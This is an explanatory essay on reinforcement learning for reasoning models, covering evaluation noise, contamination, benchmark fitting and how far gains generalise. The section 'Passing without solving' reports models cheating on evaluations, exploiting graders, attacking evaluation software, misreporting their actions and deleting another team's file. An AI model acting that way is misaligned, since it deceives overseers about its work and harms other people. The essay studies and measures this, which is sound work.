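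Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning, since a model that has found the right method should give it more probability. The loss becomes a problem when the model concentrates its probability on one method too early. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which gain probability at the expense of the alternatives, and proposes adjusting the weight of those tokens. It also finds that in models with more severe collapse, confidence matches accuracy less closely.

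Another common remedy is to raise the upper clipping limit, for example by letting a token's probability increase by up to 28% instead of 20%, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, is less effective. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that it delays the collapse but doesn't stop entropy from falling.

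Low entropy doesn't always reduce the number of problems a model can solve in several attempts. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found no consistent fall in pass@5 or pass@10 after RL. In one model, DeepScaleR, RL raised pass@1 on the 2024 AIME by 9 points but pass@10 by only 0.2. These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, who saw base models solve more problems than RL-trained ones when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

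### Thirty questions and one seed

Hochlehnert and colleagues mainly asked whether reported gains are real. They tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, and found that scores on small mathematics tests varied by 5 to 15 points. The models were already trained, so none of this variation came from training, and retraining them with new seeds would have added more.

The 2024 AIME set has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a single run can't even register a two-point gain. Averaging over several runs helps, but slowly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on R1's outputs) averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If a second model varies as much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of

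$$\sqrt{4.8^2 + 4.8^2} \approx 6.8 \text{ points}$$

Even if the second model is truly two points better, it will score lower than the first in nearly 40% of single-run comparisons. Each model would need about 46 runs before a two-point gap equaled two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Those runs would establish only that one model was better on these 30 questions.

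Other details can matter as much. The same model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over seeds. Changing the temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under uniform conditions, with ten seeds for AIME and three for MATH500. Some of their results, in percent, were:

| Model after RL | Starting model | AIME 2024, before and after | MATH500, before and after |
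|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7, 28.9 | 84.9, 85.1 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7, 37.0 | 84.9, 87.8 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7, 28.0 | 64.3, 79.4 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3, 19.7 | 64.6, 83.9 |

The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for Open-RS, the $42 project that Raschka described, were not confirmed in the study. Nor were those of several other models built on the same distilled model, though DeepScaleR's were. RL on base models brought clear gains much more consistently, but the resulting models usually scored no higher than Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions. Open Reasoner Zero was the main exception, beating its instruction-tuned counterpart on five of six tests. The study is therefore strong evidence against many small claimed improvements, especially in models that had already learned to reason from R1's outputs, but it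 does not show that RL has no effect.

### Baselines measured too low

Running more seeds doesn't help if the starting model was tested badly. Chandak and colleagues examined seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and the paper on training with one problem. They compared the scores these papers reported for models before RL with Qwen's official figures and those in *A Sober Look*. In most of the papers, the starting scores were so much lower that the true gain from RL was unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested model before RL. Likely causes of the low starting scores include the wrong prompt format, poor temperature settings, limits on answer length, and software that failed to recognize correct answers.

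A different baseline score can greatly change the apparent gain from RL. *Spurious Rewards* reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before RL, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Against the higher baseline, the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29 points to about 14, the gain from coin-flip rewards shrinks from 21 points to about 6, and the gain from rewarding the answer format disappears. In the one-problem experiment, the starting score was 36.0%, but a retest gave 51.7%, which reduces the gain from 38 points to about 22.

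These subtractions are rough, since better test settings might also have raised the scores after training. Chandak and colleagues concede that some of the official scores used worked examples in the prompt, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Their audit also isn't independent of *A Sober Look*, because Ameya Prabhu worked on both. Still, with a weak baseline, a model that has only learned to put its answer where the grader looks for it appears the same as one that has improved at mathematics.

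### What large laboratories have solved

Large laboratories appear to have most training problems under control. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, trained a model for 100,000 GPU-hours without a collapse, and their recipe was also stable on a large mixture-of-experts model. The recipe they started from had become unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of rollouts were hitting the length limit, so a shorter experiment would have missed the problem. Computing only the model's final layer in 32-bit numbers raised the starting recipe's estimated performance ceiling from 52% to 61%, but made little difference once the other improvements were in place.

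They also trained the final recipe three times. The estimated ceilings differed by so little that they treat two points as the margin of error. This variation is far smaller than the swings on AIME, partly because they tested on 1,000 problems with 16 attempts each. It suggests that RL can be quite reproducible with a good recipe and a large enough test.

Few outsiders can afford to repeat the three runs, each of which took about 16,000 GPU-hours. Even at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, the three would cost nearly $100,000. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on this scale exclude most academics, and they did the 100,000-GPU-hour run only once. Microsoft and Meta have reported smooth progress over their own long runs, but published curves don't show how many earlier runs collapsed or how often engineers had to restart from a saved copy of the model.

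## Is RL training fitted to the tests?

Large tests and repeated runs can measure a model's score to within a point or two, but even a precise score can be a poor guide to how well the model works in use. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever said he found it hard to reconcile models' results on difficult evaluations with their much smaller economic impact. He gave the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points that out, it brings back the first.

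Sutskever suggested two explanations. One, which he called the more whimsical, is that RL makes models too single-minded to do some basic things. The other is that evaluations influence which RL tasks companies train on. Companies used all the text they had for pretraining, so they didn't need to decide what to include. For RL, they have to build every environment and must choose from a huge variety. Sutskever has heard that all the companies have teams that produce new environments. He thinks these people want the model's scores to look great at launch and take inspiration from the evaluations, perhaps without noticing.

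Basing training tasks on the tests would explain high scores combined with disappointing work only if models also generalize poorly. If practice on test-like tasks made a model better at everything, it wouldn't matter where the idea for the tasks came from. And if developers chose tasks without considering the tests, poor generalization would lower the test scores too.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practices for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best, and another who practices for only 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever written and then generate more.

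The analogy shows that a score is weaker evidence of general ability when a lot of specialized practice went into it. It doesn't show that practice harms anyone, because the second student did well on a hundredth of the practice and so was probably more talented to begin with. Sutskever more or less grants this when he says that such students have the "it" factor. He offered the whole account as a possible explanation for the mismatch, and he had no data on other companies' training tasks, only what he had heard.

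### Four routes to a flattering score

Developers can fit a model to its tests in at least four ways, often without intending to:

- Contamination: the training data contains the test's questions or answers, so the model can recall them.
- Lookalike training: developers build practice tasks that share a test's topics, format and grading but not its actual questions.
- Selection: developers use test scores to choose which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), settings or version to publish.
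- Grader exploitation: the model finds a way to pass the check without doing the task.

Sutskever's explanation is about lookalike training, which is also the hardest of the four to detect. A simple decomposition shows why. Let *S* be a model's published score. Let *F* be the score it would get on fresh questions of the same kind with the same grader, *V* the share of those fresh questions that it really solves, and *U* its success rate on the tasks that users bring to it. Then

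$$S - U = (S - F) + (F - V) + (V - U)$$

Suppose that *S* is 80%, *F* is 77%, *V* is 72% and *U* is 50%. The published score overstates performance in use by 30 points, but a check with fresh questions would find only 3 of those points. Anyone who ran that check would correctly conclude that the published score was only slightly too high as a measure of performance on fresh test questions.

Contamination and lucky selection raise *S* above *F*, and grader exploitation raises *F* above *V*. Lookalike training raises *S*, *F* and *V* together, but *U* rises less if little of the skill carries over to other work. Some difference between *V* and *U* would exist without any RL, because test questions are tidier than real work, but critics argue that RL has widened it.

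This differs slightly from overfitting in the statistical sense, which means doing well on the training questions and worse on new ones of the same kind. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separates overfitting from over-optimization, in which training keeps raising a stand-in measure while performance on the real goal first improves and then gets worse. In Sutskever's account, the benchmark is the stand-in and the developers do the optimizing. Patel joked that the real reward hackers are human researchers who focus too much on evaluations.

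### Recalling the question

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested for contamination by giving models the first 60% of each question and counting how often they reproduced the rest word for word. A model that has never seen a question shouldn't be able to do this.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

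The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. Its pretraining data clearly contained much of MATH-500 and some of the solutions, since its answers included coherent reasoning and Python code.

The researchers then generated random arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized, and trained the same Qwen model on 700 of them. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. The researchers conclude that the large gains from random rewards on MATH-500 came from memorization. Clipping favors tokens that are already very likely, which include most tokens in a memorized solution.

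This is good evidence that memorization mattered, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Long random arithmetic problems are a different kind of task from competition problems, as well as being new, so a habit that helps with one may be useless for the other. The answers also had so many decimals that the researchers had to give partial credit for near misses instead of the usual pass or fail. Their result with accurate rewards matters more for the case against RL, because RL produced a real gain on questions that cannot have leaked.

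The leak also came from pretraining. RL made the model better at reproducing what it had memorized, so part of the published gain from RL was recall, although it looked like progress in mathematics.

### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known programming test, was also contaminated. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code before the repair, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the test. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

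Engineers audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features beyond those in the description. In one task, the description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

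Flaws like these lower scores by failing correct work, but they also make contamination more helpful to a model's score, because a model that has memorized the original fix can use the name that the tests expect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning used the release notes of a later version of the software. If all 31 successes depended on memorization, they added about six points to its score.

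To check other models, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so in one case from a prompt with little more than the task's ID. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the total effect on their scores is unknown. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

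OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination. But in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. By then, frontier models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the test. Some of these have such loose tests that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers counted 34.1% of tasks as broken, with loose tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Even if the model passed every sound task and every loosely tested one, it must also have passed tasks with misleading descriptions or unreasonably strict tests, amounting to about 5% of the test. A model can pass those by guessing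 well from the surrounding code, by remembering the repair, or by having learned from similar tasks what hidden tests usually check. The last of these would be an effect of lookalike training, but the audit doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Practice on the same kind of question

Training on tasks that resemble a test is hard to detect, because there are no leaked questions to find and companies rarely publish their RL tasks. DeepSeek, which disclosed more than most, used 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub in nearly the same format as SWE-bench. This doesn't prove that SWE-bench inspired them, since GitHub is the obvious source of programming tasks with automatic checks, and SWE-bench uses it for the same reason. Developers and evaluators both need tasks that a program can grade, so training and test tasks will tend to become similar even if nobody looks at the evaluations.

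Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much it helps to train on the test itself. They ran RL on a benchmark's training questions, ran it separately on the test questions, and compared the resulting models on the test. If *P*<sub>train</sub> and *P*<sub>test</sub> are the two models' scores, the Oracle Performance Gap is

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

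A large value would mean that a model gains a lot by seeing the test in advance. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores in percent were:

| Benchmark | Before RL | RL on training questions | RL on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler, a set of competition problems | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA, medical exam questions | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

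Training on the test gave almost no advantage. The result also held for a Llama model, a second RL algorithm and three other sets of reasoning questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer distinguish real generalization from pattern matching.

On a more favorable reading, a model that does as well on new questions as on the ones it practiced has not overfitted in the ordinary sense. Most machine-learning researchers would be pleased with that result. RL also makes it likely, because the model learns so little from each rollout that it memorizes a test slowly. Each question received five rollouts in each of five passes, so the model got at most 25 pass-or-fail results per question.

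Both readings leave open what the model learned. Training on a tenth of the questions produced most of the gain, reaching 73.6% on MATH and 72.9% on HeadQA. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower on HeadQA than the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family (52.2% against 55.0%), which suggests that it had trouble with something other than medicine, perhaps the answer format. A model can learn a test's conventions from a few hundred questions, and it doesn't matter which ones. The resulting gain on that test is real, but there is little reason to expect it on other tasks.

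Chen and colleagues contrast these results with supervised fine-tuning, where training on the test questions made a big difference. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test questions and 42.0% after fine-tuning on worked solutions to the training questions. But their fine-tuning is a poor baseline for judging RL because it made the model worse even on the questions used to train it. The model had scored 68.8% before fine-tuning.

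Their other experiments tested where the gains stop. In one, they trained on 2,000 closely related problems and tested on five groups of problems, each less similar in meaning to the training problems than the last. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the closest group, then 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25, and lost 2.5 on the farthest. A smaller model showed the same steady decline, from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. Each group had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is only two problems, which is weak evidence that training did any harm. The steady decline in both models is more convincing, and is what one would expect if *F* and *V* rise with training while success on more distant tasks doesn't.

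Another experiment sorted mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty. After training on the hardest level, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 12 points on the problems it had practiced but only 2.5 on new problems of the same level. This looks like overfitting that an average over all levels would hide. But the 3-billion-parameter model gained only 3 points on the practiced problems and 25 on the new ones. These results are too inconsistent to show whether hard problems are a special case.

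Chen and colleagues also rewrote problems so that a familiar rule no longer applied. In one, the model had to find the number of divisors of 12 by adding two numbers instead of multiplying them, but it multiplied anyway. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones. The researchers interpret this as the model reciting instead of reasoning. But they report no score for the untrained model, which may have been just as prone to applying the familiar rule, so the experiment doesn't show that RL caused the weakness.

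### Choosing the winner

Suppose a company saves ten equally good checkpoints and publishes the one with the best score. The best of ten random draws is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a true average of 28.7% and a standard deviation of 4.8 points for one small model on the 2024 AIME. With that spread, the best checkpoint would score about 36%. The company would gain about seven points without improving the model or publishing a false figure.

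Careful researchers also make this kind of selection because it is so convenient. In part of the difficulty experiment, Chen and colleagues kept whichever checkpoint scored highest on the same test set they used to report results. They disclose this selection, which may account for some of the gains on fresh problems.

The best-documented commercial case involves human votes instead of automatic checks. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions added about 100 points to the rating. On a chess-style scale, a 100-point lead means winning about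 64% of the votes.

Trying several versions and keeping the best is ordinary product development, and if voters really prefer one version, releasing it is sensible. But readers of the leaderboard couldn't see the versions that lost, and had no guarantee that the listed version was the one the company sold. The ratings of companies that tried fewer versions were also not comparable with those of companies that tried more.

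Singh and colleagues also tested lookalike training. When they increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of conversation, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge that the company felt disadvantaged by it. Their experiment shows that a company with this data could have fitted its models to the Arena, but not how much any company did so or whether it used RL.

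### Passing without solving

RL can teach a model to exploit a grader because a rollout that passes without solving the task gets the same reward as a real solution, so training makes both more likely.

The problem is worst on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves a task legitimately in 1% of rollouts and exploits a loophole in the checker in another 3%. Three-quarters of the successes that RL reinforces then come from the loophole. On an easy task that the model solves legitimately in 60% of rollouts, the same 3% would make up only about one success in twenty. Developers who train on harder tasks therefore also need better graders.

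The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this behavior in its hacking tests, where a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside the task's rules as cheating, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the evaluation software. All five models attempted to cheat, at rates ranging from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because AISI detected the attempts with another model, which can miss some. When asked afterward, the models didn't reliably report what they had done.

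An attempt to cheat raises a score only if it works and nobody notices. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes that no undetected cheating inflated its published results. Without such review, the effect can be large. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Their average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% when passes that involved cheating were excluded. In the decomposition, *F* is therefore about 15 points higher than *V*. Two earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, respectively, so the amount of cheating found depends heavily on the setup and on how hard the auditor looks.

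Asking the models to solve the tasks legitimately didn't stop them from cheating. The strictest wording, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after a warning. Wording can also encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round.

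Cheating is not an unavoidable result of RL, however. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, averaged over 25 scenarios that it keeps private so that developers can't train on them:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
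| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so even models from the same company can differ greatly. AISI likewise found no clear link between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, and attributed the differences largely to how developers train their models.

These percentages don't measure how far cheating inflates benchmark scores, because Gray Swan also counts other kinds of misconduct. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up disk space and deleted a large file that another team was using. Human reviewers and AI judges also make mistakes when they try to detect cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids these mistakes by planting loopholes in programming tasks, so that software can record when a model uses one. This gives reliable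 counts for the planted loopholes, though a model might treat them differently from the ones it finds for itself.

### What fresh questions can detect

Evaluators can measure contamination by publishing some of a test's questions and keeping the rest private. If a model does better on the public part, it has probably seen those questions or something very close to them. The method takes little effort and gives convincing results, but it can't be used on many tests. Of the 47 benchmarks that leading companies cite, CodeSOTA's *Every lab quotes the same benchmarks. How many can you train on?* classifies 33 as fully open, with both questions and answers on the internet. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* points out that the private part also has to stay private. That is hard to guarantee when evaluators must send the questions to a company's servers to test its model.

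Comparisons of old and fresh questions have given mixed results. *Why the Leaderboard Lies*, an online guide to benchmarks, cites a test in which the worst-affected families of models scored up to 13% lower on new grade-school mathematics problems than on the public set. Qwen's exact recall of MATH-500 and its failure to complete any question from the 2025 AIME also point to contamination. But Chen and colleagues found almost no difference between practicing a test and practicing similar questions, and in Khatri and colleagues' run, performance improved steadily on problems held out from training. Contamination is therefore a serious problem for particular tests and models, but it can't be the general explanation for gains from RL.

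None of these comparisons tests Sutskever's explanation. Fresh questions written to the same pattern share the topics, format and grader of the old ones, so a model trained on tasks that resemble the old questions should do well on both. A private set of questions will therefore show no gap whether he is completely right or he is wrong and the model has become better at programming in general.

To tell these apart, evaluators have to change the kind of task while testing the same skill. For example, they could ask for the same repair in an unfamiliar project and have its maintainers judge the result instead of using the usual hidden script. GDPval, which OpenAI mentions as a model for future evaluations, partly does this. Professionals write its tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the work as a whole. Developers could also help by disclosing which environments they added before a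 release and which evaluations those environments resemble. Without that disclosure, outsiders can establish that companies have the motive and the means to train for the tests, and that such training would work, but not how much of a given score it explains.

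## Do the gains carry over to other tasks and to real work?

Training a model on tasks that resemble the tests makes its scores misleading only if the skills it learns don't carry over to other tasks. Before RL became a way to teach language models to reason, researchers studied how far RL skills carry over by using video games with program-generated levels. They could train an agent on some levels and test it on new ones with the same rules.

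Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a game in which a character must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. They trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, for 256 million steps each. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had practiced, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. An agent that trained on a new level in every game did best.

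A follow-up, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), extended the test to 16 games, together called Procgen. Agents needed roughly 500 to 1,000 training levels before they could cope with new ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 to score as well on new levels as on the training levels. Beyond a certain point, adding levels also improved scores on the training levels, which suggests that variety helped the agents find methods that work across levels.

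A person who has finished a few levels of a game can usually manage the next one, but these agents, like the early Atari programs, began training with no prior knowledge. A language model starts RL with broad knowledge from pretraining, so it might apply a new skill to a much wider range of tasks than they could. It might also lose some of that broad knowledge during RL.

### From mathematics to law and medicine

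In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-weight models whose RL training data was public. They compared each with the model it had started from, on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, and a third group of medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, RL raised scores by 2.9 points in the areas the models had trained on and lowered them by 3.2 points elsewhere.

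The results behind these averages vary widely. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in the area it was trained on and lost 23 outside it, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 in both. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the area they were trained on. The medians also show a gain in the trained area (1.7 points) and a loss outside it (2.5 points), so a few extreme models don't account for the pattern. But the 18 models also differed in their algorithms, data and settings.

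Hu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained three copies with GRPO, each for one pass through 40,000 problems from a single area. The changes in pass@1, in points, appear in Hu and colleagues' first version of the paper:

| Training problems | Change in the same area | Change in the other two areas |
|---|---|---|
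| Mathematics | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| Programming | +4.2 | −1.1 |
| Other subjects | −3.1 | +0.5 |

The mathematics run did better outside mathematics than the table suggests. It gained 1.7 points on programming and lost 1.9 on the third group of tests. The combined figure is −1.8 because it counts every question equally, and about 97% of the questions must come from the third group. Training on mathematics helped with programming, which also has strict rules and exact answers, but not with law or medicine. The gap between gains inside and outside mathematics grew during training and leveled off after about one full pass through the data.

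A second RL algorithm gave similar results. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points outside it. Hu and colleagues consider this the same pattern because the gap between the gains was again about five points. But for users, a small gain outside mathematics is quite different from a small loss.

Some scores are also too low to be measuring knowledge. One finance model fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe, on which random guessing would score about a third. The model must have failed most questions for a reason other than lack of knowledge, perhaps because it answered in the wrong format, so the fall is poor evidence that it became worse at medicine.

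A second group reached a much more favorable conclusion. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter base model, only on mathematics. One copy learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same problems, written by a larger Qwen model. The average scores, in percent, were:

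| Type of test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

RL on mathematics improved scores on all three groups of tasks, while supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced scores on the last group, which includes answering questions in a conversation and following precise instructions. The paper reports 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores in that group average 51.0.

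To compare models, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index for each group of tests *g*:

$$\text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}, \qquad \Delta R_g = \text{average of } \frac{R_{\text{model}} - R_{\text{base}}}{R_{\text{base}}}$$

Here *R* is the score on one test. An index of 100 means that the average relative gain outside mathematics equals the gain in mathematics. The RL model's index was 79.6 for other reasoning tasks and 29.3 for tasks that need little reasoning.

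The first of these figures depends mostly on one test, a set of planning questions called ACPBench. Without it, the index would drop from about 80 to about 15. The ACPBench score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%, while the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 42.6% to 57.7%, a relative gain of 35%. The starting score on ACPBench is also below what guessing would give on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so much of the gain may come from learning to give an answer that the grader could read.

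Some of the damage from supervised fine-tuning may also be of this kind. On HaluEval, where a model judges whether a text contains made-up information, the fine-tuned model scored 2.3%, though random guessing on yes-or-no questions would score about 50%. RL's gains on programming (29.7% to 40.6%) and science are harder to explain away like this.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compare RL with different things. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), where SFT means supervised fine-tuning, is the best-known defense of RL on this point. It trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it with a rule changed in each. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in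 the test. In a navigation task, the training used compass directions and the test used left and right.

With text input, RL raised the model's score under the new card rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. In the navigation task, RL raised the score from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. RL did much better than supervised fine-tuning, but its gain in the card game was small, and the model still failed 85% of the time. The new tasks also closely resembled the old ones. RL needed a little supervised fine-tuning beforehand because the original model didn't reliably produce answers in the required format.

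*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied whether a model keeps its existing abilities rather than whether it gains new ones. It used either RL or supervised fine-tuning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then measured older abilities such as common-sense reasoning and programming. When the two methods reached the same score on the new task, the RL model had forgotten much less.

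Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves the model. There are usually many ways to succeed at a new task, and RL tends to find one near the original model because it learns from rollouts that the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward solutions from another source, which may be far away. They measured this distance with KL divergence, which is how much the trained model's token probabilities differ from the original's. The distance, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images and 71% in the language models. In the small experiment, they also trained on supervised examples constructed to require as little movement as possible, and this caused even less forgetting than RL. The small movement protects the old abilities, so the reward may not be necessary for that.

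Huan and colleagues found the same pattern inside their models. On mathematics questions, RL shifted the models' internal activity less than half as much as supervised fine-tuning did. RL changed the rankings of connectives such as "But" and "So" the most, whereas supervised fine-tuning also changed the rankings of many words unrelated to the task.

| Study | Starting model | New tasks | RL against the starting model | RL against supervised fine-tuning |
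|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Distilled from R1, already trained to reason | Different subjects | Better on programming after mathematics, worse on law and medicine | Not compared |
| Huan and colleagues | Base model | Different subjects and simple language tasks | Better | Better, often by a lot |
| Chu and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | The same tasks with a changed rule | Somewhat better | Far better |
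| Shenfeld and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | Abilities the model already had | Little change | Less forgetting |

The starting model probably explains much of the remaining difference between the first two studies. A base model has never learned to answer questions properly, so RL on mathematics can teach it to finish its reasoning and state an answer clearly, which helps on almost any test. A model distilled from R1 has already learned this, so further RL has to improve something more specific, which helps less with medicine.

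The experiments suggest that RL usually preserves a model's range of abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does. Its gains extend to tasks with changed rules and to related subjects, but not reliably to subjects that depend on different knowledge or looser kinds of judgment. The controlled runs trained models with at most 14 billion parameters on one subject at a time, while leading companies train much larger models on many subjects at once.

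### Two accounts of narrowness

Toby Ord, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, hypothesizes that RL produces narrow skills because each reward carries so little information, enough to teach a few things in great depth but too little to teach many things at once. DeepMind hoped that its Atari program would use what it learned in one game to learn others, but practice on one game usually interfered with learning the next. Its Go program played far better than any person, but DeepMind had no system that could play Go that well and also play tic-tac-toe.

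By contrast, for every subject that developers had in mind, pretraining text covered thousands of others, from fashion advice to the politics of the Ming dynasty. So if a new model did better on a test, it had usually improved in many untested areas too. The public kept finding abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that OpenAI hadn't known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL grows, because companies choose the topics for RL and models will improve mainly on those.

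Ord's argument gives a good reason to doubt that RL will teach subjects it doesn't cover, but a weaker reason to expect that a good reasoning habit will be limited to one subject. A few thousand bits are too few to hold the facts of medicine but enough to hold an instruction to check one's work, which is useful nearly everywhere. In the 13-parameter experiment, 208 bits of change improved scores on six mathematics tests, which shows how much a small change can do when the model already understands the subject. Ord's game-playing examples also involved programs that, unlike language models, started with no general knowledge.

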